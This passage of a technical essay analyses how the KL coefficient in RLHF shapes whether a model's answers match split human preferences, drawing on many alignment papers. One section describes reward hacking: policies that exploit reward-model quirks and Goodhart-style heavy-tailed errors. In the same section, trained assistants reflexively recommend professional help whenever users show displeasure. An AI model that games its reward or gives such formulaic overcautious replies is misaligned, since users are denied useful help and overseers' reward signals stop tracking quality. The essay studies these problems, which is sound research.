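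More data wouldn't improve the fit. In any Bradley–Terry model, the product of the probabilities of preferring blue to red, red to green and green to blue equals the product for the three opposite preferences. In the color example, the first product is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second is zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this property to prove that a population can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when each group within it fits perfectly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues that the distortion from pooling everyone's choices depends on how widely their preferences vary.

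Developers sometimes discard the split before fitting begins. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. A 70/30 vote then enters the data as unanimous, and no choice of α or β can recover the 30%.

Abandoning the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against any rival policy. Without a penalty, if one option beats every other, the policy always gives that option, which is blue in the color example. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth transformation of this game's payoffs can produce exact preference matching.

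Kim and colleagues propose a rule that works directly from the pairwise votes. Everyone whose favorite is blue prefers blue to each alternative, so blue's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise vote share. The rule computes this upper limit for every option and sets the policy's shares in proportion to the limits. In the color example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green, so the policy's shares match the first-choice shares exactly.

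It doesn't always work so well. Kim and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences among ten colors. For each color, they divided the share the policy gave it by the share of people who liked it best. The lowest ratio was 0.09, compared with 0.0000 for DPO, so at least one group still got less than a tenth of its proportional share. The policy's answers also beat the original model's in only 62% of comparisons, against 86% for DPO.

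No rule that uses only pairwise vote totals can always match the proportions of first choices, because populations with different first choices can produce the same totals. Suppose half of a population ranks coffee, tea, juice and the other half ranks juice, tea, coffee. Every pairwise vote is tied, and nobody ranks tea first. In a second population, half rank tea, coffee, juice and half rank juice, coffee, tea. Every pairwise vote is still tied, but now half the population ranks tea first and nobody ranks coffee first. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the three drinks equal rewards in both populations, so a preference-matching policy offers each a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that with ten options, no method limited to these totals can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share.

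The totals don't show how each person's choices are related. In the first population, everyone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers tea to juice, while in the second, they all prefer juice to tea. Asking each rater for two comparisons and keeping the answers linked would distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

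## The case for letting the policy depart from the odds

A developer who knew everyone's preferences would still have to decide whether a model's answers should match their proportions. Some researchers think the answers should also reflect the reference model. Others want every good answer to appear equally often. It might also be right for the model to always give the majority's answer, because the minority is mistaken or because more people would be satisfied. These aims call for different KL coefficients, and some can't be achieved by adjusting the coefficient alone.

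### The reference as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

We can sample from the same posterior, $\pi^*$, by drawing drafts from the reference and keeping each one with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reference recommends coffee 90% of the time, the vote is 70/30 for coffee, and β = 1, then out of 1,000 drafts, 900 recommend coffee and 100 recommend tea. The filter keeps all the coffee drafts and three-sevenths of the tea drafts, about 43, so coffee makes up 95.5% of the drafts it keeps.

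On this view, the reference's pull toward coffee is information, because the reference learned what people write from an enormous amount of text, while the reward model learned from a much smaller set of comparisons. The filter also works without recognizing gibberish, because the reference rarely generates any. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference from the objective, the text became incoherent, so the reference had been keeping it coherent in a way the reward model couldn't.

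Korbak and colleagues add that a model trained on reward alone collapses, and that generative distributional control, which fits the model to a target distribution without maximizing a reward, performs comparably to RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because it minimizes divergence from a good target, and that the reward maximization is incidental.

The reference's probabilities mix two kinds of information. A tiny probability for a string of random tokens is good evidence that the string is bad, but a low probability for tea may only mean that people wrote more about coffee. Xiao and colleagues object that the reference is arguably biased, since nobody has aligned it yet, and that the KL penalty passes this bias on to the policy. A Bayesian could reply that the developer should choose a better prior, but the penalty applies one weight to the whole prior, so raising β to keep the text fluent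 also strengthens the lean toward coffee.

The Bayesian reading also supports small coefficients less than it might seem to, because Bayes' rule has no adjustable exponent. If rewards are in log-odds units, a 70/30 vote is 7-to-3 evidence for coffee, and setting β = 1 counts that evidence once. At β = 0.1 the evidence becomes (7/3)¹⁰, as if ten independent sources had each favored coffee by 7 to 3. A developer would need a reason to count the vote ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view currently offers little guidance on choosing settings like β.

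### When the reward is wrong

Staying near the reference also limits the damage from reward errors, which go through the same exponential as the vote. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the response's odds against a correctly rated one grow by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) measured how such errors build up. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores early in training. Later the scores diverged, and the reward model not used to train the policy gave lower scores, because the policy was increasingly earning its reward from quirks specific to the other model.

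They also saw this reduce variety. At one stage, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To collect the harmlessness data, they had asked people to pick the *more harmful* of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer looks like. The policies had learned to give a safe, formulaic response that earned a high score.

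*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well a KL penalty protects against this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The paper treats the fitted reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference.

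Suppose a response from the reference earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Rewards above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. If the policy changes so that they occur once in ten thousand, the average reward rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.0017, because the policy behaves as before 99.99% of the time. If the policy instead earns rewards above a billion once in ten million responses, the average reward again rises by at least 100, and the KL divergence rises by only about 0.0000024. In both cases average quality hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before.

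This doesn't work when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same change at a reward of a million would add about 100 units of divergence and raise the average reward by about the same amount.

In the formula for the optimal policy, a heavy upper tail makes $Z$ infinite however large β is, so no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward avoids the problem. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward is always bounded, but the maximum may be too high for the bound to help in practice.

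They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, which means light tails, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings that the larger model overrated, but the best ones were too improbable to be worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 to the policy's KL divergence and only 0.026 to its reward.

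This is fairly reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that independence, which they think doesn't hold for real reward models. The theorem is also an odd defense of a strong penalty, because under it true quality grows without limit as β falls toward zero, provided that quality has no upper limit and that quality and error are independent and light-tailed.

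Some evidence suggests that the explicit penalty adds little protection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at the same distance from the reference, training with a KL penalty scores higher on the reward model than stopping early, but true quality is the same. So distance seems to matter more than the coefficient, and a developer can limit it without a large β by stopping early.

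### Choosing the target before the coefficient

Korbak and colleagues separate the question of which distribution a developer wants from the question of how to train a model toward it. GX-Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that choosing a reward, a reference and a β is choosing a target distribution, so anyone who wants variety should choose a target that has it. Adjusting β is a poor way to get variety because it only trades reward against closeness to the reference.

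Their own target gives every sufficiently good response the same probability. From their formula for when two responses are equally likely, they worked out how to adjust the rewards to produce it. They call the method mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), and GX-Chen and colleagues apply it to each batch of responses during training:

1. Choose a cutoff $c$ and call a response good if its reward is at least $c$.
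2. Among the good responses, find the one that the reference considers most probable. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every good response with $r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$.
4. Leave all the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The added term is a bonus for being rare under the reference, and it is exactly large enough to cancel the reference's preference. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

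$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

for every good response. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so all good responses end up equally likely.

When the reference policy recommends coffee 90% of the time and β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF raises coffee's share to 99.998%. If both drinks clear the cutoff, coffee is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.85. Tea's reward rises from 0 to 0.85 + 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.07, and the optimal policy recommends each drink half the time. The split would be even at any positive β.

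A 50/50 policy doesn't match the 70/30 vote, though. A 99/1 vote would also produce 50/50 if both answers cleared the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.5, only coffee would count as good, and tea's share would stay near zero. The cutoff therefore determines which minority views get an equal share and which almost disappear.

MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual strings rather than of opinions. If coffee has one good wording and tea has a thousand, coffee gets about 0.1% of the answers. The entropy bonus has the same problem.

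GX-Chen and colleagues' argument still allows a developer to match the vote by writing that target into the reward. Adding $\beta\,(r(y) - r(z))$ to the new reward in step 3 makes the good responses appear in Plackett–Luce proportions. In our example, tea's reward becomes 0.98 instead of 1.07, and the optimal policy recommends coffee exactly 70% of the time at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested only the version that makes good answers equally likely.

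In the task where a model had to output 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always eliminated one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs learned to produce the two about equally often, and the models still learned the required format. This is the clearest of the MARA results because the right proportions were known in advance.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat prompts, treating the top-scoring responses in each batch as good. The table compares MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. The second column gives scores from a different reward model on held-out prompts, and the last is an estimate of how many distinct ideas Qwen's answers contain.

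| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward | Phrase variety | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the held-out reward and 0.25 for distinct ideas, so MARA's lead over RLOO on both is within the noise when it uses the usual KL penalty. That version also has the lowest variety of meaning in the table. With the reversed penalty, MARA leads RLOO by about two standard errors on both held-out reward and distinct ideas. None of the trained models varied as much in meaning as the model did before training.

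The last experiments were in drug discovery, where a language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combines how strongly a molecule should bind to its target with how easily chemists could make it. Researchers want many different good molecules from a limited number of evaluations. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm, yielded 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules across two tasks and two score thresholds, although some of these gains were smaller than the spread between runs. The number of structurally different groups of molecules didn't rise consistently, and in the largest comparison it fell from 67 to 59. MARA seems to have found more variants of the same few designs, as we'd expect from a method that equalizes the probabilities of individual strings.

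### When the minority is mistaken

The case for matching depends on split votes reflecting real differences in what people want, but some splits come from errors. Slocum and colleagues generally object to amplifying the majority, but accept that it can help when disagreement comes from random mistakes, because a low temperature then acts somewhat like a majority vote.

Suppose a question has a right answer, each rater independently finds it 70% of the time, and the reference is neutral. A policy that matches the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single rater picked at random. At β = 0.1, the policy is right 99.98% of the time. With the same coefficient, the policy favors the majority answer less strongly on close votes, which is sensible because the raters provide little evidence.

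We can work out how small β should be in this case. If each rater is right 70% of the time, every vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. With 25 raters, we'd expect a margin of about ten votes and odds of (7/3)¹⁰, which the optimal policy reproduces at β = 0.1. With a thousand raters, the expected margin is 400 and β falls to 0.0025. The Bayesian asked why anyone should count the vote ten times, and the answer is that the developer may really have that many independent raters.

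But this argument holds only if raters are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If 70% of them believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, going from β = 1 to β = 0.1 would cut the share of correct answers from 30% to 0.02%. Most pairs in real datasets also get a single vote, so the winning margin is often one vote.

Bai and colleagues seem to have treated their raters' choices as evidence about which response is better. They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this as an "evidence" model of annotation. If the choices are instead votes on what the model should do, averaging out the minority removes preferences that the votes were meant to record.

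Slocum and colleagues support the noise argument by citing 37% disagreement between raters in Bai and colleagues' data, along with other work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. Xiao and colleagues also cite 37% disagreement between annotators, but they attribute the figure to Ouyang and colleagues. The figure they attribute to Bai and colleagues is 23% disagreement between annotators and researchers.

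Both attributions are wrong. The 37% is disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between the two groups, based on about 320 examples that they suspected were a poor sample because their reward model also did worse on them. Ouyang's contractors disagreed with each other only about 27% of the time. The 23% appears to come from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers and labelers agreed 77% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A footnote by Korbak and colleagues attributes all of these figures correctly.

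If researchers and crowdworkers made random mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group chose the right answer about 75% of the time, and a small β would remove many of those mistakes from the policy's outputs. But they would also agree 63% of the time if nobody made mistakes and their different standards led them to disagree on 37% of the pairs. A small β would then make the policy follow the crowdworkers' standard more strictly.

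At least some disagreement of this kind isn't random. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Part of the disagreement over the overall preference probably came from raters weighing the two qualities differently, although a vaguer question may also produce more careless answers.

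A developer could separate noise from real differences between people by asking the same person the same question more than once. If everyone chooses at random and picks coffee 70% of the time, two answers from the same person will agree 58% of the time. If instead 70% of people always want coffee and 30% always want tea, the answers will agree every time.

### Average satisfaction

Even when the split is real, matching it may leave people less satisfied on average. Suppose each user gets a value of 1 from their preferred drink and 0 from the other. A policy that always recommends coffee satisfies 70% of users. A policy that matches the vote satisfies 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it recommends tea to 30% of coffee drinkers and coffee to 70% of tea drinkers. The 50/50 policy from MARA satisfies 50%.

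Average satisfaction changes linearly with coffee's share, so the best policy always picks the same drink unless the two tie. Maximizing this average therefore never gives a reason to match the vote, but valuing fairness between groups, or the variety a single user sees over many conversations, might.

The average-satisfaction argument doesn't show that always recommending the majority's choice is best. Suppose the tea drinkers value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, while the coffee drinkers are nearly indifferent, valuing coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.5. If everyone votes for the drink they prefer, coffee still wins 70/30, because the vote doesn't measure how strongly people prefer it. Always recommending coffee yields an average value of 0.42, matching the vote yields 0.49, and always recommending tea yields 0.65.

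Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst damage this can do. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means the policy could deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

In their notation, λ is the KL coefficient and β measures how closely each person's choices follow that person's own utilities. We'll call the second quantity κ and keep β for the KL coefficient. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person with utilities $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ picks A with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(A) - u(B))\big)$. Someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 73% of the time at κ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at κ = 5.

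If each person makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5.0 at κ = 10. The bound is lowest when individual choices are most random, because people then pick their favorite more reliably when they care more. The randomness that Slocum and colleagues would like to filter out is also what carries the information about intensity.

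Suppose, as in the kind of example used in their proof, that κ = 5 and about 20% of people value coffee at 1 and every other drink at 0, while the remaining 80% value coffee at 0 and every other drink at 0.1. The small group nearly always votes for coffee, the large group votes against it only 62% of the time, and every pairwise vote is tied. Coffee's average utility is 0.20, and every other drink's is 0.08. The fitted rewards are all equal, so no KL coefficient will move the policy toward coffee.

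Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. RLHF without a KL constraint picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion grows at least in proportion to κ, roughly twice as fast as under Nash learning. With a constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

The exponential case arises when the comparisons mostly involve responses that the reference rarely produces. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third response, C, and almost never with each other. A tiny minority loves B, most people slightly prefer A to B, and nearly everyone loves C. The fitted reward can then put B above A, because it depends on how each does against C. If the reference almost never produces C, the KL constraint keeps the policy from producing it, so the probability is split between A and B. RLHF puts nearly all of it on B, which is much worse than A for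 the average user. A larger β would be safer here. If the mistaken reward gap between A and B is small, β = 1 leaves much of the probability on A.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the problem comes from this mismatch, not from RLHF itself. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme rewards. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the log of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference produces it. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is about κ times $B$, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. A thousandfold mismatch gives a $B$ of only about 7. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant.

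Their reply restores a fairly good guarantee for the standard recipe, in which the comparisons come from the reference model's responses. It is less clear how well the guarantee covers projects such as Bai and colleagues', which combined comparisons from several generations of models. A distortion proportional to κ can also still be large. The result is evidence against the claim that RLHF fails exponentially, but it doesn't show that the majority's answer maximizes satisfaction on any particular question.

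These comparisons all assume that every user gets answers from the same distribution. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) drop that assumption in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, since many chatbots have some information about who is asking. In their example, half the users want one response and half want the other. Every fixed mixture satisfies half of them on average, but a model that can tell the groups apart satisfies everyone. Such a model would raise satisfaction from 70% to 100% in our 70/30 example.

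They tested a method for doing this on people's ratings of four real coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Averaged over runs, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But if the available information is unrelated to people's tastes, their worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a single shared policy.

### The coefficient each aim implies

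The coefficients below assume rewards in log-odds units.

| Aim | KL coefficient | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Match the vote | 1 | The reference is even between the answers; otherwise the matching coefficient, if there is one |
| Update the reference on the vote, counted once | 1 | The reference is a sensible prior for the question |
| Limit harm from reward errors | Large compared with the likely errors | The reward is bounded or has light tails |
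| Give every good answer an equal share | Any positive value | The reward includes MARA's correction, and the cutoff admits the right answers |
| Recover a right answer from noisy raters | About 1 divided by the expected winning margin in votes | Raters err independently and are usually right |
| Maximize average satisfaction with one policy for everyone | Close to 0 | The reward ranks responses by average utility, which comparisons alone can't guarantee |

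## What a coefficient of one means in real training

The coefficients in the table above assume rewards in log-odds units. In real training, the reward model may fit the votes poorly, and developers often rescale the rewards afterward. A published β of 0.1 can therefore mean a stronger or weaker penalty than it seems to.

The reward and the KL coefficient β affect the optimal policy only through their ratio. So if a reward model multiplies every true log-odds gap by a factor $c$, using β has the same effect as using the correctly scaled reward with a coefficient of β/c, which we'll call the effective coefficient. With an even reference, the policy matches the vote when the effective coefficient is 1, that is, when β equals $c$.

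If the reward model doubles the true log-odds, our 70/30 vote produces a reward gap of 1.69 instead of 0.85. Training at β = 1 then has an effective coefficient of 0.5, and the optimal policy recommends coffee 84.5% of the time. Matching the vote requires β = 2.

Dividing the rewards has the opposite effect. Suppose the rewards are correct and have a standard deviation of 2, and a developer divides them by 2 so that the standard deviation is 1. Then $c$ is one half, and a nominal β of 0.1 has the effect of 0.2. Coffee's odds are (7/3)⁵, or 69 to 1, compared with 4,784 to 1 without the scaling. To match the vote, the developer would need a nominal β of 0.5.

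### Which processing steps change the scale

Subtracting a constant from the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, since only differences in reward matter. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that this holds for a broad family of penalties, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Centering the rewards or subtracting a baseline to reduce noise in training is therefore harmless.

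Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes their scale, and therefore the effective KL coefficient. The effective coefficient stays constant if the developer computes the standard deviation once, but drifts if the training code keeps updating it, even though the nominal coefficient is fixed. When a policy settles on a few high-scoring responses, its rewards usually vary less, so the divisor shrinks and the effective penalty weakens.

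Clipping, which replaces rewards beyond some limit with the limit itself, doesn't correspond to any single change in β. Suppose the limit is 5. Rewards of 2.85 for coffee and 2 for tea stay the same. Rewards of 5.85 and 5 imply the same preference proportions, since they also differ by 0.85, but clipping makes both 5, and the policy then keeps the reference odds between coffee and tea whatever the value of β.

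Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoning model, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. A KL coefficient of β therefore acts like a coefficient of βσ on the original rewards. When the responses earn similar rewards, σ is small, so small differences in reward have a larger effect.

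Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what this does to preferences. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. In a large group, σ approaches the standard deviation of the rewards under the policy itself. If coffee's reward exceeds tea's by Δ and the policy recommends coffee with probability $q$, that standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The gap after standardization is

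$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

and Δ has canceled. A 51/49 vote and a 99/1 vote now push the policy toward coffee equally hard, so no single coefficient can match both. With real text, rewards also vary among wordings of the same opinion, which makes the cancellation incomplete. Even so, the standardized gap no longer measures log-odds.

### How the code computes the penalty

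The formula for the optimal policy also assumes that training penalizes the KL divergence itself. The code can only estimate that divergence from sampled tokens, and two estimators, K1 and K3, are common. If $u$ is the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's, then K1 is $-\log u$ and K3 is $u - 1 - \log u$.

Suppose a policy recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, the reference is 50/50, and each answer is one token. K1 is 0.34 for a coffee answer and −0.51 for a tea answer, while K3 is 0.05 for coffee and 0.16 for tea. Averaged over the policy's answers, both equal the true KL divergence of 0.08. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that many training frameworks favor K3 because it is never negative.

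Training follows the gradient of the penalty, though, and two estimators with the same average can have different gradients. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares K1 and K3 when the estimate is subtracted from the reward, as in the InstructGPT recipe, and when it is added to the loss and differentiated directly, as in GRPO. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often each response is sampled, and both affect the divergence. Differentiating the estimate directly captures only the effect of the log-ratios.

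| Estimator and position | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, β has no systematic effect, because the average gradient of $\log \pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero. This follows from the probabilities having to sum to one. A training run reported with β = 1 could therefore have had effectively no penalty. Shah and colleagues tried this setting on mathematics problems with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became unstable at every value except 0.1. This pattern looks more like added noise than an increasing penalty.

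K3 in the loss penalizes departures from the reference, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. In practice the code applies K3 token by token, so the match is exact only for one-token answers. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the reversed penalty gave coffee 94%, compared with 99.98% under the usual one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the usual direction worked better on mathematics, probably because the reversed one kept more entropy than the task needed. Someone who wants minority answers to survive might consider the extra entropy an advantage.

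We can now work out where GRPO ends up in the coffee-and-tea example. With large groups, an even reference and the reversed penalty, the policy stops changing when

$$\beta\,\big(q - \tfrac12\big) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right).$$

Coffee gets 85% at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.04, the early-2025 default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, according to Vojnovic and Yun. A 51/49 vote leads to the same shares because the formula doesn't include the size of the majority. Matching the 70/30 vote would require β = 2.29. Dropping the division by σ and using the usual KL penalty would restore the RLHF optimum, in which β = 1 matches the preference proportions.

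Shah and colleagues' results for K1 in the reward hold only when the training responses come from the current policy. Many systems train on responses from a slightly older copy of the model, in which case none of the four combinations has the correct gradient.

### Are reward models calibrated?

Even without rescaling, rewards are in log-odds units only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that across the pairs where it predicts a 70/30 split, people choose the favored response 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the difference between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

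The results vary widely between models. On the RewardBench benchmark, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% for a baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two reward models trained with its methods.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested public Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted each model's four scores into Plackett–Luce shares and checked how often responses with a given share were correct. (Their appendix omits the exponential from the shares, presumably by mistake, since Bradley–Terry scores can be negative.) Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee well-scaled rewards. The correlation was strongest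 for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

The correction in *WildReward* (2026) is closer to what a developer would need. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$ predicts which of two responses is better. If we ignore the offset $b$, multiplying a raw gap by $a$ gives the log-odds, so the KL coefficient that matches the vote is $1/a$. If $a$ is 0.5, the raw gaps are twice as large as they should be and β should be 2, as in our first example. When $a$ and $b$ were fitted on half of a benchmark, the calibration error on the other half was under 3%. That error was measured on the corrected gaps, so we can't use it to judge how far off the raw ones were.

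All three tests are limited for our purpose because they compare predictions with the correct answer rather than with how people's preferences split. Suppose 70% of people prefer the correct response to some question. A reward model that predicts 70% matches the vote, but it would look underconfident on a benchmark of such questions, where the correct response is always the right answer. Rescaling the reward to fix this would widen the reward gap between the two responses and move the policy further from the vote. Thies and colleagues do cite work by Halpern and others that calibrates a set of reward functions against how annotators split.

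*InfAlign* (2024) uses the word in yet another sense when it calls reward models "typically miscalibrated". It scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the scores didn't line up with the responses' ranks. A reward that predicted every vote perfectly could fail that test, because ranks are evenly spaced and people's preferences may not be. However, the mismatch varied from prompt to prompt, and if errors in log-odds vary in the same way, no single coefficient can correct them.

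Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β and argue that the coefficient might itself correct an imperfect reward. They note that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons, so they conclude that the bias from β may be fairly minor.

Overfitting doesn't justify the small coefficients people use. An overfitted reward model is normally overconfident, meaning its reward gaps are too large, and correcting them takes a β above 1. A β of 0.1 multiplies the gaps by ten, which is the right correction only if the reward model makes them ten times too small. Such a model would turn a 70/30 vote into a gap of 0.085, which implies a vote of 52/48. Heavy regularization could shrink the gaps, though a tenfold error would be surprising.

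### Rewards that no one voted on

A KL coefficient of one has no special meaning in much recent reinforcement learning, because the rewards don't come from preferences. For example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A gap of 1 would correspond to a 73/27 preference split if the rewards were log-odds, but here the developer chose the scale and could as easily have set the reward for a correct answer to 10.

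A small coefficient is also much easier to defend when the reward measures correctness. At β = 1, a model that starts out right half the time would be right only 73% of the time at the optimum. At β = 0.05, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model, because both earn the same reward.

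The difference between the two kinds of reward may explain why papers disagree so much about what coefficient is normal. Slocum and colleagues put typical values for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, citing the InstructGPT and DPO work among others. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 "commonly used" without saying by whom. Their own runs with coefficients that low include the task of outputting 1 or 2, where every valid answer earned a reward of 1. A coefficient of 0.001 in a mathematics recipe is not evidence that chatbots raise their users' preference odds to the power of 1,000.

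### Moving the reference or dropping the penalty

Some recent methods measure the KL penalty from a model that changes during training instead of a fixed one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures it from the sampler, the copy of the model that generated the training responses. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) updates the reference repeatedly, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average as the reference.

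When the reference moves, the exponents add up. Suppose each round of training reaches the optimum for a response-level reward and the next round uses the result as its reference. After $n$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{n\,r(y)/\beta},$$

so relative to the original model the effective coefficient is β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 turn a 70/30 vote into 99.98% coffee, as one round at β = 0.1 would. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, so the buildup is slower, but the coefficient now limits the speed of the change and not its final extent.

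Other runs drop the KL penalty by setting β = 0. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that, with a right-or-wrong reward, this reduces training to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with nothing to preserve diversity. Which correct answers the model keeps producing then depends on the path that training takes.

Dropping the KL penalty seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. Both versions gained about as much on the target task and lost about as little on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The paper concludes that models keep their earlier abilities because they train on their own responses, not because of the penalty. This is a reasonable argument for omitting the penalty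 in mathematics training, but it doesn't apply to contested questions, because accuracy scores don't measure the loss of a minority answer, and with a preference reward the optimum at β = 0 never gives one.

### Reading a published coefficient

| Setting | KL coefficient | Reward | Do vote shares exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
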